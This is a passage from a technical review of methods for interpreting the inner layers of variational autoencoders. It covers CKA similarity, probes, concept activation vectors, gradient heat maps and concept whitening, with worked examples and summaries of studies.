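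The passive dimensions caused most of the discrepancy. For β-TC-VAEs trained on a noisy version of dSprites, the total correlation of the means rose to about 2 as the penalty increased. Without the passive dimensions, the means and samples had similar scores, all below 0.04. The means of passive dimensions vary only slightly, but those variations correlate with the other dimensions. Sampling adds enough noise to hide them, so a pattern in the means may not reach the decoder. When the penalty was high, a classifier could predict the data's labels somewhat better than chance from the passive means alone, but not from the passive samples.

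The 2022 study uses the same effect to detect posterior collapse. As β rose, the CKA between means and samples fell. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that m dimensions are active, with no noise and equal variance, and k are passive, with constant means and pure noise of the same variance in their samples. With many inputs, the CKA between means and samples is then

√(m / (m + k))

A ten-dimensional bottleneck scores 1 if every dimension is active, 0.71 if five are, and 0.45 if two are. In practice, dimensions differ in variance, so a low score suggests that some are inactive but doesn't give their exact number. Bonheme and Grzes recommend the score because it takes much less computation than mutual information, the usual measure.

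### Generic encoders and specific decoders

If the encoder's inner layers hardly depend on the objective, they might not depend much on the training data either. Bonheme and Grzes (2023), in *How Good Are Variational Autoencoders at Transfer Learning?*, tested this by feeding CelebA faces to two VAEs, one trained on CelebA and the other on Cars3D. Up to the mean and log-variance layers, the encoder layers were about as similar as those of two models trained on the same dataset, but the decoder layers were very different.

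The decoders might have differed only because they received different latent values. To check this, the researchers retrained the mean and log-variance layers of the Cars3D model on CelebA. This made the decoders more similar, but they were still clearly less similar than decoders trained on the same data.

They also tested the conclusion by retraining parts of a VAE and inspecting the images it reconstructed, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score. The VAE had been trained on dSprites, and they used it to reconstruct images from Symsol, a dataset of symmetric solids. Reconstructions improved as they retrained more decoder layers, whether they started from the bottleneck or from the output. Retraining the mean and log-variance layers made no visible difference. They therefore advise keeping the encoder and retraining most of the decoder when generating images in a new domain.

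"Generic" could still mean that the encoders have learned the same useful features, such as edges and curves, or that they all preserve much of the input's geometry. Bonheme and Grzes favour the first explanation. The reconstructions are compatible with both, since they show only that the dSprites encoder preserved enough information about the Symsol images for a retrained decoder to use.

The latent values also transferred well to most classification tasks. The researchers trained a classifier on the means from each model and averaged its accuracy over all the labels of a dataset:

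| Images to classify | VAE trained on the same dataset | VAE trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.40 | 0.39 (Symsol) |
| Symsol | 1.00 | 0.99 (dSprites) |
| CelebA | 0.83 | 0.82 (Cars3D) |
| Cars3D | 0.59 | 0.42 (CelebA) |

The overall results on dSprites were nearly tied, but the differences for individual labels were larger. With the Symsol model, accuracy fell by 0.19 for shape and by about 0.05 for rotation and scale, but rose by 0.15 for position.

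Bonheme and Grzes warn against predicting such results from similarity scores. Two mean layers can have a high CKA because they share many variables that help with reconstruction, even if one lacks the single variable that a task requires. Conversely, a layer that holds only that variable could have a low CKA and still do well on the task.

### How dimension changes with depth

CKA compares layers with each other, but it cannot show whether a layer spreads the data over more or fewer dimensions. Camboulin and colleagues trained VAEs with bottleneck sizes from 2 to 128 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs. Each encoder had four convolutional layers, and the decoder mirrored it. They measured every layer on 5,000 test images.

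The intrinsic dimension rose from about 20 at the input to about 80 inside the encoder, then fell to roughly the size of the bottleneck. In models with a bottleneck of about 32 or more, it peaked a second time in the decoder. In models with smaller bottlenecks, it peaked only in the encoder.

The first rise in estimated dimension is surprising because an encoder layer has no randomness and cannot create new degrees of freedom. If 20 coordinates determine the image, they also determine every activation computed from it. But the estimate depends on distances between neighbouring images, so it misses variation that is small compared with those distances. Early layers may amplify this variation enough to affect the estimate. A rise in estimated dimension is therefore not a gain in information. The information imbalance confirms this, since successive encoder layers become less informative relative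 to earlier ones, even where the dimension rises.

As the bottleneck grew from size 2 to size 16, the imbalance from the bottleneck to the input fell from about 0.4 to 0.05, so larger bottlenecks preserved the images' neighbours better. Beyond 16, it rose again to over 0.4. The imbalance from the output to the input was also lowest at 16.

Camboulin and colleagues conclude that the transition occurs when the bottleneck exceeds the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they give as about 20 in one passage and about 30 in another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an intrinsic dimension of 10 to 12, the turning point was 8. The bottleneck sizes mostly doubled from one model to the next, so both results fit the proposed threshold but locate it only roughly.

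In their view, small bottlenecks pass on as much low-level detail as they can, while larger ones hold more abstract features that are useful for generating images. Passive dimensions could also explain the results at the bottleneck. A large bottleneck may have many of them, and their noise, if included in the measurement, would change which images are neighbours and push the intrinsic dimension towards the bottleneck size. But passive dimensions do not affect the decoder's output, so their noise cannot explain why the output also became less informative about the input, and at least part of the transition must have another cause. The output images did not get worse by FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones overall, so the larger models seem to have lost detail about individual images without producing less realistic ones.

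The models with large bottlenecks trained in two phases. Up to about epoch 10, the KL term rose and the output quickly became more informative about the input. For the rest of the 200 epochs, the KL term fell and the output slowly lost some of that information. The researchers describe the first phase as fitting the data and the second as generalisation. The two-peaked profile of the 64-dimensional model appeared only in the second phase, so a model may reconstruct well early in training while its layers are still changing.

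More recently, in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, McCallum and Grierson (2026) studied the decoders of three audio VAEs with probes, which are simple models that predict a named property from activations. They found that groups of units in the middle layers were best at jointly encoding pitch, tempo, brightness and bandwidth.

### Layers that seem to do nothing

A very high similarity between a layer's input and output suggests that the layer is redundant. Silva, Santos and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation*. They trained six VAE designs on 57 tabular datasets: a plain VAE and five with transformers in the encoder, the latent space, the decoder or some combination of these. The transformers let the representations of different columns influence each other.

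On average, CKA between the input and output of the transformer was high in the encoder and decoder and lower in the latent space. In the decoder, it stayed high across all four of the transformer's blocks in the datasets they examined more closely. Each block adds the result of its computation to its own input, so the output resembles the input whenever the addition is small. To check this on one census dataset, they compared the activations before the addition, E, with those after it, E′, and computed a scaling factor for each row of data:

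s = (E′ · E) / (E · E)

In the decoder, s was close to 1, and they conclude that the trained transformer acts almost like an identity function.

This check is weaker than it appears, because s measures change only along the original direction. If E is (1, 0) and E′ is (1, 1), s is 1 even though the vector has turned by 45 degrees. The high CKA makes large changes of this kind unlikely, but not small ones. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which also uses CKA, likewise notes that a high score shows that two layers have similar geometry, not that the mapping between them is the identity.

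Adding a transformer only to the decoder lowered the generated data's average fidelity score from 0.801 to 0.734 and raised the diversity score from 0.317 to 0.359. The small changes the transformer makes may be important, or its presence during training may have changed what the other layers learned. Removing the transformer from a trained model and measuring the change in output would help distinguish between these explanations.

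### What a high score can hide

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, one for position with a variance of 9 and one for scale with a variance of 1. If the next layer copies position and drops scale, the CKA between the two layers is still 81 / (√82 × 9), or 0.994, and the Procrustes similarity is 0.95. Both measures can therefore be high even when a layer has lost a whole concept.

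Bonheme and Grzes acknowledge this weakness of CKA in their 2022 study, but they also show that Procrustes greatly overestimated the similarity of two 50-column matrices with no columns in common when there were few examples. They therefore base their interpretations on the lower of the two scores wherever they have both.

A difference in only a few layers can also change how a system behaves. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained VAE-based agents on a task that involved moving dSprites shapes. Two of the agents had very similar representations in almost every layer, but only one solved the task, while the other kept choosing to move down. CKA helped locate the difference, which was in the variance layers and the last layer of the network that evaluates actions. To explain the failure, the researchers had to inspect the variances themselves,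 which showed that the failing agent was confident only about the effects of moving down.

Even a perfect similarity score does not show that two networks compute something in the same way. The CKA between the density units of the previous section's two note-counting encoders is exactly 1 on valid measures, but the encoders respond differently to a damaged file. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses two-layer linear networks and finds that networks can have similar representations without having similar functions, and vice versa. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave the same result. Networks that have to withstand random changes to their weights must use task-specific representations.

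*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but it defines representational similarity by how well one can reconstruct the whole input. Anything that preserves the whole input also preserves whatever a task requires. This guarantee does not extend to CKA, as the example with the missing scale unit shows.

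Low scores can mislead too. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving a single input in one of two identical representations reduced their CKA almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA scores between recurrent networks cluster by architecture. Bonheme and Grzes therefore do not treat a low score between an encoder layer and a decoder layer as meaningful in itself, since the two perform different kinds of operation. They interpret only how such a score changes, for example during training.

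Model stitching tests more directly whether two layers are interchangeable. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on image classifiers and finds that CKA values are harder to interpret and can differ considerably from the stitching results. For VAEs, the equivalent would be to pass one encoder's activations to the remaining layers of another model and check whether that model still reconstructs the image.

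## Reading concepts and input evidence in trained layers

A similarity score can show that two layers differ, but not which concept accounts for the difference. One can use labelled data to check whether a layer's activations vary with a particular concept, and gradients to estimate which parts of an input those activations depended on. Neither approach changes the trained network's weights or activations.

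### Training and testing a probe

To probe for scale in the second encoder layer of the dSprites network, we could run 5,000 images through the encoder, save the layer's 16,384 activations for each image, and fit a linear regression that predicts scale from them.

The linear model has to be tested on images that were not used to fit it. When there are more activations than images, it can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (ridge regression) and report R² on held-out images. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average label. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows the score expected by chance.

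McCallum and Grierson applied this procedure to 28 convolutions in the decoder of RAVE, a VAE that generates audio in real time. They trained separate models on strings, drums and vocals, then recorded activations for 500 clips per property. They fitted a linear probe and a small neural network as a nonlinear probe, and tested both on held-out clips. The table gives average R² values.

| Property | Linear probe, synthetic sounds | Linear probe, natural audio | Nonlinear probe, natural audio |
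|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Tempo | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Brightness | not tested | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Bandwidth | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

With shuffled labels, the nonlinear probe scored only about 0.03, so the results for natural audio are not due to chance. The near-perfect scores for synthetic sounds are less informative, because the pure tones in the synthetic pitch set differed only in pitch, and almost any activation that varied across them would have varied with pitch.

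In natural audio, 73% of units correlated above chance with at least three of the four properties, so the properties were not neatly separated between units. Whole-layer probes did best in the middle of the decoder, but single units correlated most strongly with pitch, brightness and bandwidth at the decoder's two ends. The researchers suggest that the middle layers spread this information over many units and later layers concentrate it in fewer.

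The researchers split the clips at random, which may have inflated some scores. Each vocal clip's tempo label came from its whole song, so if the training and test sets both contained clips from one song, a probe could predict the tempo by recognising the song. Splitting by song would rule this out.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Shuffled labels do not show whether training created the information that a probe finds. An encoder layer with random weights computes thousands of functions of the image, and a linear combination of them may predict scale well. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe is guaranteed to be able to predict a smooth enough target well from a random layer that is wide enough. In the paper's simulation with two underlying factors, about 100 random units were enough for an R² near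 1.

They also tested trained image encoders, though not VAEs. A linear probe on DINOv3, a large vision model, recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 when the researchers tuned the penalty, so a badly tuned baseline can make training look more important than it was. On dSprites, a trained encoder scored 0.42 and an untrained one 0.16, while on 3DShapes the two were tied.

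This baseline matters for VAEs because Camboulin and colleagues found that random encoder weights already preserve which images are neighbours. It would also help in interpreting the RAVE results, where individual decoder units correlated with the four properties about as strongly, or more strongly, on types of audio the model had not been trained on. McCallum and Grierson take this as a sign that the learned features generalise, but the architecture alone might produce some of the correlation. Training probably contributed too, since the nonlinear probe predicted tempo better on familiar audio (0.54) than on unfamiliar audio (0.36).

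Kutluozen and colleagues recommend also predicting the activations from the concepts. In the earlier example of a layer with a position unit (variance 9) and a scale unit (variance 1), a probe predicts scale perfectly, but scale accounts for only 1/10 of the layer's total variance. A single factor could linearly account for at most 9/10 of the variance in this layer, so scale reaches about 11% of the maximum. For the positions in the drawn scenes, the trained encoder reached 35% of its maximum and the untrained one 5%.

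A low value here shows that the probe has described only a small part of what varies in the layer. The concept may still matter, since later layers can amplify a small signal. The researchers also tried probes on a second drawing style with the same layout. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained encoder and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

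*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline without concept labels. It trains a decoder to recover a layer's input, patch by patch, and compares a trained layer with a random one and with one trained specifically for recovery. The same test could help locate the layer of a VAE encoder where a detail disappears.

A low score from a linear probe is also ambiguous, because the encoder may have discarded the information or encoded it nonlinearly. *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction* (2025) fits linear probes for atmospheric quantities to 32 latent channels and treats a poor result as a sign of nonlinear encoding. A nonlinear probe with the same controls can help distinguish these cases, although a more flexible probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the layer.

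### Present in a layer but unused

A probe can perfectly predict a concept that has no effect on the rest of the network. In the small note-counting encoder, a linear probe can predict the imbalance between the two halves of a measure, which is 2 for hidden activations of (5, 3), and its R² on new measures would be 1. But activations of (3, 5) have an imbalance of −2 and give the same density of 8, so the imbalance does not affect the latent value.

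Inner layers may often hold information that the network does not use, because a layer that computes one property usually preserves others by accident. Testing directly whether the network uses this information requires an intervention, such as replacing activations, as Roy and colleagues did. Gradients provide a weaker test that requires no intervention, because they estimate how a later value would respond to a small change in the layer.

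### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) combines a probe with such a gradient. It trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for examples of a concept from its activations for random examples. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples. Some later versions instead compute v by subtracting the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes.

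The next step is to measure how an output h changes when the layer's activations a move slightly along this direction:

S = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast h changes with each activation. In an image classifier, h is the score for a class, such as "zebra". The usual summary is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive.

A VAE has no class score, so another quantity has to replace it. For an encoder layer, the natural choice is the mean μ of one latent dimension, because a sampled value would add noise. For a decoder layer, one can use an attribute of the output, such as the sum of all pixel values as a measure of a sprite's size. The attribute has to change smoothly. The number of notes in a finished melody does not, so one could instead add up the probabilities that the decoder gives to a note start at each position.

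Suppose that a hidden layer holds the note counts a₁ and a₂ for the two halves of a measure, and that a latent mean is

μ = 0.2a₁ + 0.3 × max(0, a₂ − 2)

The concept "front-loaded" means that most notes fall in the first half. If front-loaded examples average (5, 1) and random examples average (3, 3), the difference is (2, −2). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives v = (0.71, −0.71).

| Measure | Activations | Gradient of μ | S |
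|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.14 |
| B | (4, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.14 |
| C | (3, 4) | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.07 |
| D | (2, 5) | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.07 |

Moving towards the front-loading concept raises μ when the second half has few notes and lowers it when the second half has many. The usual score doesn't show this pattern. It is 0.5 because two of the four derivatives are positive, which could be misread as no consistent effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises the score for reducing every derivative to 0 or 1, which can make it vary widely between repetitions. Reporting the derivatives themselves would avoid this problem.

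The sign of a VAE's latent dimension is arbitrary, so a score near 0 can be as informative as one near 1. Reversing the sign and adjusting the decoder to match turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 without changing the model's behaviour. The size of the derivative should also be compared with the dimension's standard deviation σ. A shift of 0.14 in the mean is substantial if σ is 0.1, but sampling noise would mostly hide it if σ is 0.9.

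### When the concept vector points the wrong way

A direction that separates two groups well can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit equals the concept (0 or 1) plus some background variation, and a second unit holds only the background variation. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71), even though the concept changes only the first unit. If the next layer depends only on the second unit, S is −0.71, which wrongly suggests that the concept affects that layer.

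*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) states its aim as finding a vector that points from activations without the concept to activations with it. In the example, the difference between group averages is such a vector, (1, 0). But this difference also includes anything that tends to accompany the concept in the data. In CelebA, a vector for lipstick would probably include much of what goes with heavy makeup.

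*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three further problems with concept vectors. Vectors for the same concept may have different effects in different layers, may be entangled with other concepts, and may depend on position. Position is a particular concern for convolutional encoders, because the standard method flattens all feature maps into one long vector. If most of the example squares are on the left of the image, the vector for "square" will partly represent "left". The paper recommends fitting vectors in several layers, checking the expected relations between concepts, and plotting how a vector varies across the image. It also describes a significance test that compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors.

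*FastCAV* (2025) follows the original method in treating poor separation at a layer as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept by that layer. As with probes, the layer may instead encode the concept nonlinearly. Good separation doesn't establish that the layer learned the concept through training, since an untrained layer may separate the examples just as well.

### From a concept vector to pixels

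Gradients can also show which input pixels a concept depends on. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, did this with concept vectors in the bottleneck of a VAE. To get each vector, they averaged the latent values of faces with an attribute and subtracted the average for faces without it. They used the dot product of this vector and a face's latent values as a concept score, in place of a class score. The gradient of this score with respect to each pixel gave a heat map.

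On CelebA, the maps for hats and eyebrows highlighted the expected regions. For smiles, the result depended on the gradient method. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, highlighted the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient, which uses a stricter threshold, highlighted teeth and cheeks. Both methods used the same model and concept score, so at least part of the difference came from the method. Brocki and Chung also cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a sharp, face-like map may be weak evidence of what the encoder used.

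Dark features were often missing from the heat maps. To test why, black squares were added to some images and blue squares to others. The concept scores clearly separated images with and without a square for both colours, but the heat map failed to highlight the black square. The encoder had registered the square, so the fault lay in the gradient calculation. Adding a square is a useful check for any heat map because the experimenter knows exactly where the relevant evidence is.

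### Gradients from latent values to feature maps

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, stop the gradient at an inner encoder layer instead of the pixels. Their method adapts Grad-CAM, a way of producing heat maps for image classifiers, and works as follows:

1. Encode an image and sample a latent vector z.
2. Choose a latent value zᵢ and a convolutional layer with feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on.
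3. Calculate the gradient of zᵢ with respect to every position in every feature map.
4. Average the gradients over all positions of each map Aₖ to get one weight αₖ per map.
5. Add up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative values to zero.

Enlarging Mᵢ = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ) to the size of the image gives the heat map for latent dimension i. Repeating the process gives one for each dimension.

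Suppose two feature maps each have 2×2 positions. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left and a weight of 0.5, and the second has an activation of 2 in the bottom right and a weight of −1. All other activations are zero. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, so the final heat map shows only the top left.

Discarding negative values makes sense for a class score, where the aim is to find evidence for the class. It is arbitrary for a latent value, because reversing the sign of zᵢ would make the heat map show only the bottom right instead. *SALVE* (2025) uses a related method that avoids this by taking the absolute value of the weighted sum. It produces heat maps for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. These features can also take positive or negative values.

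Averaging the gradients can also hide a feature map's influence on a latent dimension. Suppose a latent dimension represents horizontal position, and its gradient is −1 on the left half of a feature map and +1 on the right half. The average is zero, so this feature map contributes nothing to the heat map, even if the latent value depends on it entirely. These heat maps should therefore work better for latent dimensions that respond to a feature's presence than for those that respond to its location.

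Sampling can also make two passes with the same image produce different heat maps. Since z = μ + σ × ε, the gradient of a sampled value includes the gradient of σ multiplied by the random noise ε. Liu and colleagues note that repeated sampling gives a distribution of maps, which one can average.

### Finding anomalies and separating heat maps

Liu and colleagues used their method to locate anomalies. They trained a VAE only on normal images, added up the latent means of a test image, and sent the gradient of this sum back to the encoder. They compared the resulting heat maps with the usual maps, made by subtracting the reconstruction from the input, on surveillance video of a walkway where cars and bicycles were anomalous. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen normal one.

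| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between input and reconstruction | 0.86 |
| Heat map from encoder layer 1 (50×50 positions) | 0.89 |
| Heat map from encoder layer 2 (25×25) | 0.92 |
| Heat map from encoder layer 3 (12×12) | 0.91 |

All three layers did better than the reconstruction difference, and the middle layer did best. Later layers usually combine information from larger regions but have a coarser grid, so the layer that gives the best heat map may not be the one that contributes most to the latent value.

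Results on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and textures with defects, were more mixed. The AUROC was 0.98 for hazelnuts and 0.95 for leather, higher than for any of the four other methods. For capsules it was 0.74, while one of the other autoencoders reached 0.94. For screws, the heat maps had the highest AUROC (0.97), but their best overlap with the marked defects was only 0.17, compared with 0.34 for a plain autoencoder. AUROC can be high even when the outline of a small defect is poor, because most pixels are normal and easy to rank.

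These results show that the heat maps often coincide with defects. They don't establish that the maps faithfully describe the encoder, since a map could highlight defects only because unusual textures cause strong activations. The choice of score adds to this doubt, because the signs of the latent dimensions are arbitrary and the contributions of two dimensions can cancel in the sum.

The researchers also used the heat maps during training. They added a penalty to FactorVAE for overlap between the maps A and B of two latent dimensions:

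2 × Σ min(A, B) / Σ (A + B)

The sums run over all positions. The penalty is 0 if the maps do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. On dSprites, the best score on the disentanglement metric proposed with FactorVAE rose from about 0.82 to 0.90 at a similar reconstruction error. The best β-VAE scored 0.73.

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained 120 VAEs on dSprites and 120 on MNIST, with β set to 1, 5 or 10. They made a heat map of the input pixels for each latent mean and measured how similar the maps of different dimensions were. Raising β made the maps slightly less similar on MNIST (a rank correlation of −0.15 between β and similarity) but more similar on dSprites (0.43). Separating the maps may help training, but these results suggest that well-disentangled dimensions do not necessarily have separate maps.

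They explain the dSprites result by saying that different factors can depend on the same pixels. The edges of a sprite reveal both its position and its scale, so two dimensions that represent these factors separately may both depend on the edges. Individual maps were also inconsistent. One latent dimension depended on the interior of a square in one image and only on the square's edges in a similar image.

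### Attribution without choosing a latent dimension

If single latent dimensions are hard to interpret, one can instead ask which pixels matter for the whole latent vector. The method that Crabbé and van der Schaar propose turns the vector into a single number, so that existing attribution methods can work with it. For an input x with representation f(x), they define

g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

Here f(x) stays fixed while x′ varies. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributes to g at x′ = x. Strongly active dimensions get more weight, and those with a value of zero get none.

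For example, let an encoder have two input pixels, p₁ and p₂, and two outputs, 2p₁ + p₂ and p₂. If both pixels are 1, the representation is (3, 1), and

g = 3(2p₁ + p₂) + 1(p₂) = 6p₁ + 4p₂

Compared with a black image, the first pixel contributes 6 and the second contributes 4. These add up to 10, which is also the squared length of the representation, 3² + 1². Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this relation holds, up to a constant, for any linear attribution method whose scores add up to the output it explains.

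Rotating the representation also leaves the scores unchanged, because rotation does not change dot products. This makes the method suitable for inner layers, where f can be the encoder up to any chosen layer and the individual axes may have no particular meaning. However, the heat map covers everything the layer represents and cannot isolate a concept.

To check their method, the researchers covered the highest-scoring parts of inputs and measured how far the representation moved. They tested an image autoencoder, an autoencoder for heart signals and an image encoder trained without labels. In each case, covering the highest-scoring parts moved the representation much further than covering random parts. Covered images may look unlike anything in the training data, which weakens the test, but the comparison with random covering partly accounts for this.

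They also extended methods that explain an input through similar training examples. One such method finds the training examples whose representations are nearest to the input's. The highest-scoring examples shared the test input's class label much more often than the lowest-scoring ones, although the models had trained without labels.

### Relevance propagation through a decoder

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from an output without relying on gradients alone. It gives the output a total relevance, divides that relevance among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the simplest version, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive 6 and 2.

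Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, combined this with a VAE to explain a separate classifier. A heat map of pixels leaves people to work out which properties of the image mattered, so the researchers assigned relevance to latent dimensions instead. They encoded and decoded an image, then added back the residual (the difference between the original and the reconstruction) so that the classifier received exactly the original image. They then propagated relevance from the chosen class back through the classifier and the decoder to ten latent values.

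For a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, varying the two most relevant latent dimensions seemed to change hair length and style in the decoded images. The evidence for the VAE version consists of such examples, which cannot show how often its explanations are right.

The residual is a particular limitation because it is a constant in the calculation and belongs to no latent dimension. If the classifier relied on an earring that the VAE failed to reconstruct, the explanation would not connect the earring to any latent dimension. The method also explains the classifier's decision, and uses the decoder to translate latent dimensions into pixels. In principle, relevance propagation could be used to study the decoder itself by starting from an attribute of its output and recording the relevance of each inner layer.

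### Recent applications

Several recent studies apply these methods to autoencoders, mostly as aids for a practical task.

- **Cancer scans:** *Interpretable Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis in Rectal Cancer MRI* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the last spatial layer of a VAE encoder, which has 80 feature maps of 8×8 positions, and displays the top 25% of values. This cut-off always highlights a quarter of the image, however weak the evidence is.
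- **Radar:** *Generative Latent Alignment for Interpretable Radar Based Occupancy Detection* (2026) trains a VAE whose latent space aligns with text descriptions of empty and occupied rooms. This provides a class score, which the method traces back to the third encoder block. In the example shown, the heat map isolates a region related to presence and suppresses most of the background.
- **Music:** *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) trains a probe to predict which notes are sounding from the latent values of an audio VAE. The training data include added noise, because the probe later has to work on the partly noisy latent values of a music generator.
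- **Data maps:** *MEDALLION* (2026) trains a neural encoder to reproduce a low-dimensional map of a data set made by another method, such as t-SNE, and then applies attribution to this encoder. The explanation describes the substitute encoder, which may reach the same coordinates through different input features.

Only the cancer and radar studies examine inner layers of a VAE, and both use the resulting heat maps mainly as illustrations.

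### Where the evidence was and what the encoder computed

Even an accurate heat map does not show how the encoder combines the pixels it highlights. Suppose a sprite's left edge is at pixel 10 and its right edge at pixel 18. One latent dimension represents its width, 18 − 10 = 8, and another represents its centre, (10 + 18)/2 = 14. Each depends equally strongly on the two edges, so heat maps that show only the strength of dependence would look the same once scaled to the same brightness.

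Signed gradients would distinguish these two cases, because moving the left edge to the right reduces the width but raises the centre coordinate. But gradients describe only the effects of small changes to one input, and in a nonlinear encoder they may differ for another image. They also don't show which intermediate quantities the encoder computed, or in which layer it combined the two edges.

Probes can supply part of this missing information. If both edge positions are decodable in one layer and the width becomes linearly decodable only in the next, the encoder may have subtracted one position from the other between the two layers. This is a hypothesis, because later layers could use a different signal that happens to vary with width. McCallum and Grierson raise the same concern about their decoders, where a unit that correlates with pitch may track another acoustic property.

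## Training a layer to have named axes by concept whitening

Probes and concept vectors identify a concept's direction in a layer after training, but that direction rarely aligns with a single unit. Concept whitening changes the layer so that each chosen concept gets its own unit. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced it for image classifiers in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues proposed applying it to MeasureVAE's encoder and decoder, with musical attributes, genres or moods as the concepts.

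### Centring, whitening and rotating

A concept whitening layer takes a vector of activations x and computes

x′ = QᵀW(x − μ)

Subtracting the mean μ centres the activations. The whitening matrix W then makes the units uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. It comes from the covariance matrix of the activations:

W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ

The columns of D are the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, and Λ holds its eigenvalues. W squeezes the cloud of activations along its wide directions and stretches it along its narrow ones so that the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Rotating the whitened cloud keeps the units uncorrelated, so one can choose the rotation Q to match axes to concepts.

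Each concept j needs a set of nⱼ examples. If qⱼ is the column of Q assigned to that concept, the best Q maximises

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ qⱼ · W(x − μ), subject to QᵀQ = I

where the inner sum runs over the examples of concept j. This is the average activation of each concept's examples on its own axis, added up over the concepts. The constraint keeps the axes at right angles and fixes their length at 1. Without it, training could increase the sum forever by lengthening the axes.

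For example, the two hidden units of the note-counting encoder from earlier sections hold the number of notes in each half of a measure. The concepts are "dense" and "back-loaded" (more notes in the second half), and each has only one example, measure A for "dense" and measure D for "back-loaded".

| Measure | Activations | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 8) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
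| B | (2, 2) | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| C | (6, 4) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| D | (4, 6) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The mean is (5, 5). Each unit has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, because measures with many notes in one half tend to have many in the other. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, which gives

W = [2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3]

For measure A, the first whitened value is 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1. After whitening, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, but neither unit corresponds to a concept. A scores 1 on the first axis and D scores 1 on the second, for a total of 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that q₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and q₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), raises the total to its maximum, 2.83. The first unit now represents density, and the second represents the imbalance between the halves.

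Whitening also removes information about scale. Measure A has six more notes than average, and measure D has only two more notes in one half than in the other, yet both get a value of 1.41 after whitening. A property that barely varied in the original layer, or even noise, can therefore look as prominent as one that accounted for most of the layer's variation.

### Alternating with ordinary training

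Chen and colleagues train the network and the rotation in turns:

1. Run a batch of ordinary data through the network and update its weights on the usual loss, keeping Q fixed. Compute μ and W from the batch, and keep running averages for use after training.
2. After every 20 batches, run the concept examples through the network and update Q, keeping everything else fixed.

An ordinary gradient step would stretch the axes or change the angles between them. The second step therefore uses a Cayley transform, a formula that converts the gradient into a small rotation.

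In a convolutional layer, the method treats every position in the feature maps as a separate data point, so whitening mixes feature maps but not positions. Each concept gets its own map showing where it appears. The method reduces this map to one score by taking the maximum within each small region and averaging these maxima.

The concept labels affect only Q, so they do not directly train earlier layers to compute the concepts. The method can only align an axis with something the main loss has already led the layer to represent. In contrast, the penalty in latent space regularisation trains the encoder. If all the other weights were frozen, a concept whitening axis would be a linear probe that has to be uncorrelated with the other axes.

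### Results on image classifiers

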